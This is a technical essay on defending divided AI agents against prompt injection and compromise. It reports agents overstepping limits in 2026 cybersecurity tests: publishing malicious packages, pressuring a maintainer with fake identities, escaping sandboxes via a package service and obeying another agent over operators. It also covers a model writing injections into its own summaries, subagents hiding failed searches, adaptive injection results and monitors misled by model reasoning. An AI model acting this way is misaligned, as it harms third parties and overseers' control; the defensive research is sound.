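TV is the *total variation distance* between what the authorizer reads when a notice is genuine and what it reads when the notice is forged. For any description, a genuine notice has some probability of fitting it and so does a forged one, and TV is the largest gap between those two probabilities. If TV is 0, the two kinds of notice look exactly alike, and if it is 1, someone could always tell them apart.

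Suppose the only clue is whether a notice sounds routine or urgent, and that 90% of genuine notices and 70% of forged ones sound routine. TV is then 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so an authorizer that accepts 90% of genuine notices must also accept at least 70% of forged ones. If the attacker copies the landlord's usual format closely enough, TV falls to 0, and the authorizer accepts forged notices as often as genuine ones.

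No prompt, detector or stronger model can get around this bound, because all of them work from the same text. The bound also explains why the summarizing models flagged instructions but not data, since genuine notices contain account numbers but no orders addressed to an AI.

### Separate inputs for the agent and the authorizer

The same paper's remedy lets the agent read the summary while the authorizer reads only what the user wrote. When a user message arrives, the harness attaches a cryptographic tag that nobody can forge without a secret key. At compaction, ordinary code copies all the tagged messages word for word and signs the complete, ordered list. Before Progent derives a policy, a gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. If any check fails, the policy allows no tool calls.

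Each check stops a different attack. The tags stop an attacker from adding a fake message. The signed order stops an old request, such as last month's payment, from being replayed as a new one. The count stops an attacker from dropping a later message, such as "cancel that". The checks take less than half a millisecond.

Code copies the messages, so a bad summary can't change what the authorizer reads. This is useful even without an outside attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a September 2026 OpenAI report on a model in training that wrote prompt injections into its own summaries.

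They tested the gate on 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, with GPT-4o mini as the agent:

| What the authorizer reads | What the agent reads | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request, before compaction | The full conversation | 2 | 27 |
| The summary | The summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Only the follow-up message | The summary, as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| The user's messages, through the gate | The summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
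| The user's messages, through the gate | The summary, as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| The user's messages, through the gate | Only the user's messages | 1 | 26 |

No attack succeeded through the gate while the agent read the summary. The attack in the last row also succeeded before compaction, so compaction didn't cause it. Where a policy behind the gate still allowed the attacker's action, the user's request hadn't specified the recipient.

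With only 40 episodes, a true failure rate of several percent would be easy to miss. The table also doesn't show that the gate is better than moving the summary out of the request slot, which stopped every attack and allowed almost as many tasks. The rent test is better evidence for the gate. A policy derived only from "pay this month's rent" did not restrict the recipient in any session, because the account number was in an earlier message. The gate's policy blocked all 34 of GPT-5.4 mini's attempts to pay the attacker.

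OpenAI has added a simpler protection to Guardian, which reviews the agent's actions in Codex. Guardian now keeps the user's messages separate and attributes summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle, and it worked as well as their gate while everything stayed inside one program. It failed when the messages passed through a file the agent could edit, because an attacker could insert old messages there. The cryptographic tags are unnecessary if the harness keeps the messages where the agent can't write.

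Like summaries, a parent agent's messages can pass for the user's. In all 78 Claude Code subagent transcripts that Fei and colleagues examined, the parent agent had written the first user message. They expect the gate's design to work for subagents and long-term memory but haven't fully measured either. The gate also accepts anything users paste into their messages, so a thief's notice counts as the user's words if the user copies it in.

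The gate also can't determine whom the agent should pay when the user has left that to a document, and labels couldn't settle this case either. If the user writes "pay the account in the landlord's notice", the authenticated messages contain no account number, and the bound applies again. Either someone has to authenticate the notice, for example through a digital signature from the landlord, or the user has to check the account number and type it in so that the authorizer can restrict the payment to that account.

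## Keeping credentials and network access out of the sandbox

Checking the account number protects the user only if every payment goes through the payment tool. If the bank credential is stored in the sandbox where the assistant runs its code, a program there could read it and pay the thief directly. That payment would involve no tool call, so neither the payee check nor the authorizer would run.

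A planted instruction might trick the model into writing such a program by presenting it as a routine test, or a malicious PDF might exploit a bug in the text extractor. A copied credential keeps working after the session ends, until someone revokes it. When Anthropic ran everything in one container, an attacker who obtained the agent's tokens could have started new, unrestricted sessions and given them work.

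### How Managed Agents separates the parts

In Managed Agents, the product Anthropic described in April 2026, the harness runs outside the container and treats it as one more tool:

`execute(name, input) → string`

The harness sends a tool's name and input, and gets text back. The same call works whether the tool runs in a container, on a customer's own server or on a phone. If the container crashes, the model gets a tool-call error and can request a new container. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the separately stored session log and resumes from the last event.

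Credentials reach outside services in two ways. For a code repository, the set-up process uses the repository's access token to copy the code into the sandbox and configures Git to use the token, so Claude can fetch and push changes without handling it. For other services, the access tokens stay in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls a tool that uses one of these services, the call goes to a proxy along with a separate token that identifies the session. The proxy gets the matching access token from the vault and makes the call, so neither Claude nor the harness receives the access token.

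The repository arrangement looks weaker. Git normally stores such a token in a plain text file next to the code, where any program in the sandbox could read it, and Anthropic didn't explain in April how it prevents that. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) lists GitHub tokens among the credentials in the vault. The vault encrypts them and releases them only in response to a signed request.

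### Using a credential without holding it

The vault removes the agent's permission to read a credential, but the agent can still cause most of the effects the credential allows. The table follows the April design:

| Component | What it holds | What it can still bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness | The context and the session's tools, but no credentials | Any call those tools accept |
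| Sandbox | Files and a working connection to the repository | Harmful code in the repository; anything its network access allows |
| Proxy | A credential from the vault, for each call | Any use of the credentials it can fetch |
| Vault | All the stored credentials | Release of a credential to the wrong requester |
| Session log | Every model call, tool call and result | A restarted harness that resumes from planted text |

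In the invoice example, the vault would hold the bank credential. If the thief's email leads the planner to request a payment to the wrong account, the proxy attaches the credential and the payment goes through. The proxy is then a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

The vault does prevent worse losses. With a copy of the credential, the thief could take £10,000 a day from anywhere until the user noticed. Through the proxy, the thief can act only while a deceived agent is running, and the log records every payment.

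Every use of a vaulted credential goes through the proxy, so the proxy is a good place for a per-call check like ScopeGate. But a check on tool calls doesn't cover what code in the sandbox pushes to the repository over its own connection. The repository therefore needs its own rules, such as requiring human review before anyone merges a change. Many companies automatically build and run whatever reaches the main branch, often with further credentials, so the authority to push can extend well beyond the repository.

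The log can also contain planted text. A feature called Dreaming periodically reviews an agent's past sessions and updates its memory with patterns it finds. If the log contains a stranger's email, Dreaming could become another way for that email to reach long-term memory, unless the update records who wrote what.

### Are narrow tokens enough?

A simpler remedy would be to leave a token with limited permissions in the sandbox. Anthropic calls this an obvious mitigation but objects that it "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token" and that Claude keeps getting more capable.

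One of Anthropic's assumptions about its models had already become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context filled up, so engineers added context resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this tendency, so the resets became useless overhead. An outdated assumption about an access token could do much more harm, because it would leave a security hole.

I think the objection holds against relying on narrow tokens alone. A token's scope lists permitted operations, and someone has to guess what a capable model could achieve by combining them. In a summer 2026 incident described below, OpenAI's models gained administrator access to an internal service they were supposed to use only for installing software.

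Narrow tokens are still necessary despite this objection, because the proxy uses whatever token is in the vault. If that token opens every repository the company owns, a deceived planner can reach them all without seeing the token. The vault also depends on the assumption that the model can't break out of the sandbox. A developer should therefore use both a vault and narrow tokens. Bhushan (2026) recommends this combination in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, with a gateway that holds the reusable credentials and supplies short-lived, narrowly scoped ones after a policy check.

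### Faster starts and easier repairs

The division in Managed Agents, unlike the graphics compartment in Windows NT, made sessions start faster. Previously, every session had to wait for a container to start and copy the repository before the model could produce anything, even if the session never ran any code. Now the model can start at once, and the harness requests a container only when the agent needs one. The median wait for the first token of a response fell by about 60%. The 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%.

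These figures don't measure how long a whole job takes. An agent that needs a container must still wait for it at some point, and each file edit now has to go through an interface instead of happening directly. Anthropic hasn't published how much time this adds.

The old design also made failures hard to fix. If the container failed, the session was lost. To find out why a session was stuck, an engineer had to open a shell inside a container that often held user data, so in practice Anthropic couldn't debug the session.

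Customers can now run the sandbox inside their own private network, so that their code and files never leave that network. This protects the files from outsiders but may give the agent's code easier access to other internal systems, so the customer has to restrict what the sandbox can reach. Agents can also use several sandboxes and pass them to each other. Passing on a sandbox also passes on authority, so these transfers need the same limits as AgentCap's delegated tokens.

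### When test agents reached real systems

In July and August 2026, three organizations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real systems during cybersecurity tests. The agents had to solve hacking exercises in simulated networks, usually by finding a hidden piece of data. To measure what the models could do, the testers had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, figures also reported in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

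In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox or tried to. AISI had opened the connection so agents could download tools, and hadn't expected them to use it against people. Some prompts were also misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended scope. The misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behavior, because some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions.

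*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests that were supposed to have no internet access. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company left the connection open, although the prompts told Claude there was none. Models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Anthropic was initially able to reach two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

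Anthropic found these three incidents by searching about 141,000 test runs. In September it disclosed a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief and that the models were reckless. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

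The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead treats the four incidents as a problem with outside suppliers, because one supplier built all the tests. That explains why the connection was open, but not why the models kept going.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents broke out of their sandboxes. The sandboxes had no direct internet access and could reach only an internal service that supplied software packages. That service did have internet access, and the agents found flaws that let them send requests through it. They also left messages for each other there, although they were supposed to be working separately. They went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

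An OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the package service in July didn't understand how extensive it was. They rebuilt the service, and the agents soon found another way out. OpenAI's security monitoring didn't raise the alert that led to the full investigation until July 19.

Bhushan distinguishes a *containment failure*, as at OpenAI, from an *authority failure*, as at AISI, where without breaking anything the agent could do more than anyone meant to authorize. Anthropic's incidents fall somewhere in between, because the models didn't break out but the testers believed the environment was closed.

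### Which inner divisions would have helped

A credential vault would have made little difference in most of these cases. In the main AISI case, the agent created new identities, and in Anthropic's incidents, the models took credentials from the organizations they had entered. A vault protects the operator's own keys, so it might have limited the later damage inside OpenAI, where agents reached secrets stored in a research cluster.

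Keeping the planner away from untrusted content wouldn't have prevented the incidents either, because no outsider had planted instructions and the agents were pursuing the task they had been given. But at OpenAI, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to. An authorizer that read only the operator's own messages would have found no permission to run the code.

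Per-call authorization would probably have missed much of what these agents did, because they worked mainly by running programs. A check on a tool call covers the command but not necessarily its effects outside the sandbox. For an agent that can run arbitrary code, the limit has to be on the network connection itself.

At AISI, dividing the agent by job could have helped the most. One module could download the tools before the exercise, and the agent that attacks the simulated network could then run without internet access. All 19 actions took place on the live internet, so this split would have prevented them. It would also have made the test less realistic, since a human attacker can look for new tools at any time. AISI has since chosen finer controls on internet access, along with monitoring during the run. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*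 (2026) reports that these changes were in place by October 1 and that most testing could resume.

A list of permitted websites is safer than an open connection, but it has to distinguish downloading from publishing. Mythos 5 did its damage through a public software registry, which many developers would put on such a list because agents need to install packages from it.

Like Netscape's DNS helper, OpenAI's package service had the power an attacker would want as part of its ordinary job. A safer version would hold packages that someone had copied in beforehand, accept no files from agents, and have no internet access. Taking over that version would not have brought the agents any closer to the internet. OpenAI's new network controls are similarly meant to ensure that compromising a single workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

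Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if its test environments had been isolated as intended. The plan already had the right division, but the tests lacked a check that it had been carried out. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been relying largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the exercise can be solved, and run a monitor that can stop the agent.

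A monitor has to check the facts independently of the model's account. Anthropic tested several monitors on the old transcripts, and its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. But monitors that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An authorizer that reads the agent's summary has the same weakness.

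Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. Some evidence suggests that wording and context matter. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

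Even so, a lower rate of harmful actions is no substitute for a boundary that blocks them. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time. AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm regardless of whether the models "behave as expected".

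By default, Anthropic's cybersecurity tests now allow only one outside connection, to the model's own API, and keep the API keys outside the test environment. The incident at OpenAI is a reason to treat that connection with as much suspicion as any other. The component that handles it should only forward requests to the model, and should have no route to the wider internet that an agent could use.

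## Measuring how much harm a compromised module can still do

OpenAI's sandboxes failed because its agents could misuse a supporting service that had internet access. A developer can look for such weaknesses in advance by taking each module in turn, assuming an attacker fully controls it, and working out the worst it could do.

### Compromising one module at a time

The test has four steps:

1. Pick a module and assume it does whatever an attacker wants. If it contains a model, it can return any output its interface accepts. If it is ordinary code, it can also use every credential and network connection it holds.
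2. List the effects it can cause directly and through other modules, again relying only on checks in inspected code.
3. Write down the worst case in units the user cares about, such as pounds lost or messages read. Include damage that outlasts the session. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns that restoring from a backup may fail if the agent's own account can alter the backups.
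4. Do the same for the undivided agent, and compare.

Suppose again that the invoice assistant's bank allows £10,000 a day and its mailbox holds 6,000 messages. Suppose also that its mail credential permits reading but not sending.

| What the attacker controls | Most money a thief could get | Mail the attacker could read |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the undivided agent | £10,000 a day | 6,000 messages |
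| Harness | None, if the payment tool keeps the payee list itself | Suppliers' PDFs, if the mail tool enforces its own limits |
| Planner | None | None |
| Mail tool | None | 6,000 messages |
| Text extractor or email reader | None | One PDF |
| Payee check | None | Two values from the PDF |
| Payment tool | £10,000 a day | None |

Averaging the rows would be misleading because strangers can reach some modules much more easily than others. In the undivided agent, the part that reads strangers' mail can also make payments. After the division, only the payment tool can lose the £10,000, and it is ordinary code that receives no text from the mail. The email reader is then untrusted code in Bernstein's sense as far as the money is concerned, because it can't send any to a thief whatever it does.

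The table also shows that the mail tool can still read everything, so a bug in it matters as much as before. The harness's row applies only if the tools are separate programs with their own limits. If the harness runs the tools itself and holds their credentials, its row is the same as the undivided agent's.

### Attacking the running system

A tester also has to attack the real system, because the code may not match the design described in the table. The tester should separately record how often the agent attempts the harmful action, how often the action takes effect, and how many legitimate tasks the defense prevents.

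Each figure can be misleading without the others. When Mellafe Zuvic tried a subtle payment fraud on two cheap models, both attempted the forbidden payout in all 10 of their trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. A tester who counted only attempts would think the system was broken, and one who counted only completed payouts would miss how easily the models were fooled. The tester also has to count lost work, because an agent that refuses every request has no completed attacks either.

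The attacks should adapt to the defense. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this for attackers who can't see inside the agent. The attacker has a goal, such as redirecting a payment, and a place to put text that the agent will read. The model Gemini 3.1 Pro receives a ranked list of earlier injections with the number of times each one worked. It suggests why some failed, writes a new injection and receives its success rate. After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the best new injection. The same text has to work across different user requests, because a real attacker rarely knows what the user will ask.

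Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses with five models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites, which contain 389 pairs of user tasks and attacks. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini, the easiest of the five models to attack, with the weakest defenses first:

| Defense | Stock attack succeeded | AutoDojo succeeded | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
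| PromptGuard (filter) | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| Reminder (prompt) | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent (limits actions) | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT (limits actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE (limits actions) | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
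| CaMeL (limits actions) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The four defenses that limit what the agent can do rank above all six that try to make it recognize or ignore bad text. DRIFT plans the tool calls in advance and has a model judge departures from the plan. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument comes from untrusted content.

PIGuard deletes sentences that look like injected instructions. It removed the standard attack, a message addressed to the "AI assistant". AutoDojo then generated a bill with a one-cent "account verification fee" and a notice that the payment destination had changed. PIGuard deleted nothing from the bill, and the agent paid the attacker. The trick is almost the same as the thief's email about the supplier's new bank account, and every sentence in the bill could appear in an honest one.

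CaMeL was the most robust defense overall, but it also caused the largest loss of legitimate work on four of the five models. On four models, between 0.3% and 1.8% of AutoDojo's attacks got past it, all in the travel suite. Some of these may be harmless. Garby and colleagues mention an earlier attack on CaMeL in that suite that was scored as successful only because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word.

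The order of the other three is less certain. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, DRIFT let through 9.0% of the attacks and Progent 3.6%. Ma and three others who worked on AutoDojo also built ROPE, so an independent test of ROPE would be useful. Ma and colleagues also ran a second benchmark, AgentDyn, with two models. With Progent, the models completed less than 7% of the harmless tasks, compared with 47% and 37% without a defense. The researchers left CaMeL out because it needs extensive policies written for each suite.

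Attacks also tend to succeed less often when the user's request is more specific. With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details. The rate rose to 31% when the agent had to read a detail such as the payee from a document, and to 54% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The last figure comes from only 24 cases, but most of the weaker defenses show the same order.

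AutoDojo's figures are closer to a minimum than to a worst case. It sometimes did worse than the stock attack because its injections must differ from the ones it started with. A real attacker could use whichever worked better. More rounds also helped the attack a little, raising its success rate against PIGuard from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve.

### What a result of zero means

CaMeL's zero on GPT-4o mini doesn't prove that attacks never work. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

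*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A success rate above the bound would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For large *n*, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 47 | 6% |
| 141 | 2% |
| 389 | 0.8% |

ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls from an adaptive attacker, so by this formula it might still allow up to 10% of such calls. In another test it accepted all 10 legitimate calls, so it might still wrongly refuse up to 26% of legitimate calls.

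The trials must be independent, which repeated runs of the same attack are not. With two of its three models, Randori resisted the attack in all 141 runs where the plan contained something the attacker could use. These runs covered 47 pairs of tasks and attacks, each run three times, so Garby and colleagues count 47 trials. Their interval for the failure rate, which they calculate slightly differently, extends to 7.6%.

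The formula also assumes that the tested attacks are a random sample of the ones the agent will face. Hand-written attacks aren't, because testers only write the ones they can think of. Adaptive attacks aren't either, because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones, and a real attacker who finds one that works will keep using it. The bound can therefore be far too low. PIGuard stopped all 389 stock attacks on GPT-4o mini, which gives an upper bound of 0.8%, but AutoDojo then succeeded 28% of the time. The bound is still useful for rejecting strong claims based on few trials, but it doesn't cover kinds of attack that nobody tried.

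For ordinary code, a success rate may be the wrong measure. An early bug in ScopeGate let through every payment with an amount of NaN, though the code still blocked every ordinary payment over the ceiling. No number of tests with ordinary amounts would have caught the bug, but a careful reader of the code could have found it.

### If the model itself has the wrong ends

So far the attacker has been an outsider, but a model might also pursue bad ends of its own or have a hidden behavior that someone trained into it. Matsuoka describes an agent that works normally for months until an email with a particular combination of topics triggers a dormant rule to delete every repository and backup the agent can reach. Testers may never find such a rule by sampling the agent's behavior, because they would have to happen to include the trigger in a test.

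Mellafe Zuvic argues that a check outside the model works even when the model is compromised. To move money, the model has to produce a tool call. The check compares that call with a policy the model can't change, regardless of why the model made the call. A payment to a thief's account therefore fails whether the cause was a planted email, a backdoor or a misread digit. Nobody has to detect the backdoor first, which matters because finding one in a model's weights is still an open research problem.

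The argument is sound for harm that a single governed tool call would cause, and the module-by-module test relies on it. But it supports only some of the divisions in earlier sections. Keeping the planner away from strangers' text doesn't help if the planner itself is compromised. Labels may not help either. The ranking that Nikolaou and colleagues use gives the most trust to values written in the plan, so a planner that had learned the thief's account number in training could write it there. A list of payees that the planner can't edit would still stop the payment.

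Endorsement creates a similar gap. Garby and colleagues note that without it, even a fully compromised model's plan can do only what the tools' checks permit, but that nothing stops a planner from endorsing untrusted data freely. If the planner might be compromised, only the user or inspected code should be able to endorse data. The policy's inputs must also be independent of the model. Fei and colleagues showed this with Progent, which derived its policy from a model-written summary. The resulting policy named the attacker, and Progent enforced it correctly.

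A compromised module can do some harm without a tool call, because ScopeGate doesn't restrict the text an agent returns to its user. A planner that can't pay the thief could write, "Hartley Print has confirmed its new account by phone. Please add it to your saved payees." If the user adds the account, the payee check will approve a payment to the thief. The planner's authority, in Miller and Shapiro's sense, includes whatever it can persuade the user to do. The user should therefore confirm a new account outside the agent.

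Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. If each payment is capped at £500, twenty payments can each pass the check and together use up the bank's £10,000 daily limit. A running total would catch this case, but someone has to think of adding it, and nobody can list in advance every harmful combination of reading, writing and sending.

Matsuoka uses invented numbers to show how testing parts separately can miss such an effect. Two classes of agents can pass on a malicious message that copies itself. Within each class, an infected agent infects fewer than one other on average, so an outbreak confined to one class would die out. But the classes also infect each other, and their combined growth factor is 1.092, so each generation of infections is about 9% larger than the last. Isolating the agents from each other and limiting what they store reduces the factor to 0.381, and the outbreak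 ends.

### Modules that share a model can fail together

Testing with one compromised module at a time assumes that modules fail independently. That assumption is doubtful when the planner, the reader and a reviewing module all run on the same model, as they might to save money. A backdoor in that model would be present in all three, and a sentence that misleads one may mislead the others. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) found that a critic running on the same model as the planner often approved plans that an injection had altered.

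*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two agents built on one model fail on the same mission. Each agent failed on about 38% of missions. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Of the 2,418 missions on which at least one failed, both failed on 2,177, or 90%. In this test one agent handed its work to the other, so the first agent's mistakes could have caused the second's, but the same pattern appeared when the agents worked without seeing each other's output.

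Using a different model for one of the agents reduced the dependence without removing it. Kim, Garg and colleagues help explain why in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Using models from different companies may therefore become less useful as models improve.

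Using a different model as a reviewer can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had produced the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from using two different models.

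Neither lenient nor strict AI reviewers are accurate enough to guard a bank account. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten recent models each review 2,180 code changes, half of which were wrong. The lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes, and the strict ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

The compromise test therefore needs an extra row for each model, in which every module that uses that model is compromised at once. In the invoice assistant, the planner and the email reader share a model, but even together they can't pay the thief, because the payee check and the payment tool are ordinary code. If the developer had used the same model for the payee check and let the payment tool accept any account the check approved, the extra row would show £10,000 a day.

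## What division does to oversight, and how to keep the overseer's view

When a divided agent does something wrong, the *overseer*, a person or system that reviews what the agent does and can stop it, has to notice and work out which module caused it. Division can make this harder because each module has only part of the information about the task. In the invoice assistant, the email reader might find the words "already paid" in the PDF, but it can return only an account number and an amount. The values match, so the planner goes ahead and the user pays the bill twice.

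### Facts lost between modules

In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) used simulated compliance work at a bank to measure how often facts disappear in this way. The agent plays an analyst who checks customers against sanctions lists and looks for signs of money laundering. Written rules determine when the analyst must escalate a case and when escalating it is a mistake. Li and Wang created 100 tasks by varying the names, countries, amounts and ownership stakes in five basic cases.

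Of the 626 episodes, 596 compared three ways of building the agent with the same tools and rules. In the single loop, one model does everything. In the pipeline, intake, research and decision stages run in order, and each passes only a summary to the next. In the third design, an orchestrator assigns work to subagents with limited tools and sees only their written reports.

In the hardest tasks, a fact has to cross two handoffs before it reaches the module that must act on it. The table shows how many of the facts that an agent had discovered in these tasks were missing from the handoffs:

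| Model | Single loop | Pipeline | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 (0%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 (0%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single loop scores zero by definition because it has no handoffs. It can still overlook a fact in its own context, but this measure doesn't count that.

Losing a fact caused both too little and too much escalation. In one case, a customer's company has a hidden owner whom the bank must screen. Under the orchestrator, Qwen found the owner in 10 of 25 runs but lost the fact in 8 of those. The deciding module then had no sign that anyone needed screening, so it failed to escalate. In the opposite case, the customer has the same name as a politically exposed person, someone whose public position creates a risk of bribery. The date of birth and nationality don't match, so the rules forbid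 escalation. Qwen found the mismatch in 16 of 25 runs but lost it in 14 of those. The deciding module then had an unresolved match and escalated an innocent customer. Telling the agent to escalate whenever it is in doubt would therefore fix the first case but make the second worse.

In these failures, the module that breaks the rule has acted reasonably on the information it received, so an overseer who examines only that module will find nothing wrong with its reasoning.

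Division helped Qwen find facts. The orchestrator found relevant facts in 27 of 100 episodes and the single loop in 16, perhaps because delegating led to more specific questions. But the orchestrator lost those facts in 22 of the 27 episodes and kept them in only 5.

The study has serious limits. Both models are old, and only 8 of the 596 runs fully succeeded, meaning the agent finished the task, escalated correctly and broke no critical rule. Even the single loop nearly always failed, so handoffs can't be the main reason these agents did badly. The 3% and 6% for gpt-4.1-mini each rest on a single lost fact. The 95% confidence interval for 1 in 18 runs from about 0.1% to 27%, so the figures are too imprecise to show that one design is worse than the other for that model. The scoring program also searches handoffs for particular tokens, such as `dob_mismatch`, and may miss a fact that a model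 put in other words. Li and Wang say they haven't shown the effect in frontier models or ruled out that better prompts would remove it.

### Newer models and repeated summaries

Newer models also seem to lose information at handoffs, though the evidence comes from games and not bank work. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. An agent has to work out the rules over several attempts, or "lives", and can score up to five marks in each life. Liu compared one agent that plays eight lives and remembers everything with a chain of eight agents that play one life each and pass on a note of at most 300 characters. A note of that length can hold all the rules of any of these worlds, because each world's designer had written them out within the limit.

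All six models learned less in the chain, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. To find out why, Liu varied what the writer of the note could see and what the next agent received. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in lives five to eight, in the ten worlds where it lost the most:

| What the next agent receives | Average marks out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
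| The same, with instructions to list what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 1.57 |
| A note of the same length, written from the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Everything, because the same agent plays every life | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did no harm as long as the new one got the full record. Most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous summary, and telling the agent to keep a more orderly list didn't help. A rule that can be recognized only with evidence from several agents' stints never gets recorded, because no single agent sees enough to notice it. An overseer who reads only the latest handoff lacks the same information as the next agent.

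Subagents also leave failures out of their reports. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on looking up facts on the web, either directly or through subagents that returned only a final answer. In one run, the orchestrator told a subagent to get a growth figure from the World Bank's website. The site refused automated access, the subagent didn't report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same obstacle. For facts too recent for the models to know, average accuracy was 75% with direct search and 66% when the orchestrator had to delegate. Instructing subagents to report failed searches brought only limited gains.

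### Reasoning scattered over many logs

Suppose the invoice assistant refuses to pay a genuine bill. The mail tool may have fetched the wrong PDF, the reader may have misread a digit, or the saved account may be out of date. The planner can't explain the refusal because it received only a "no".

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes how a reviewer can fail to find the cause of a bad outcome even if every agent keeps a log. Planning and deliberation are spread across several agents' contexts, so no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. The combined record may have gaps, or it may be complete but so long that the decisive step is hard to pick out. Sometimes there is no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.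 Better records help with the first two problems but not the third. The framework therefore recommends deciding in advance which person is accountable for the system, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a culprit afterwards.

One of their examples comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list. Other agents took the file's existence as proof that the list was real, and four of them spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A record of who had created the file, and from what, would have made the mistake much easier to see.

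### What division gives an overseer

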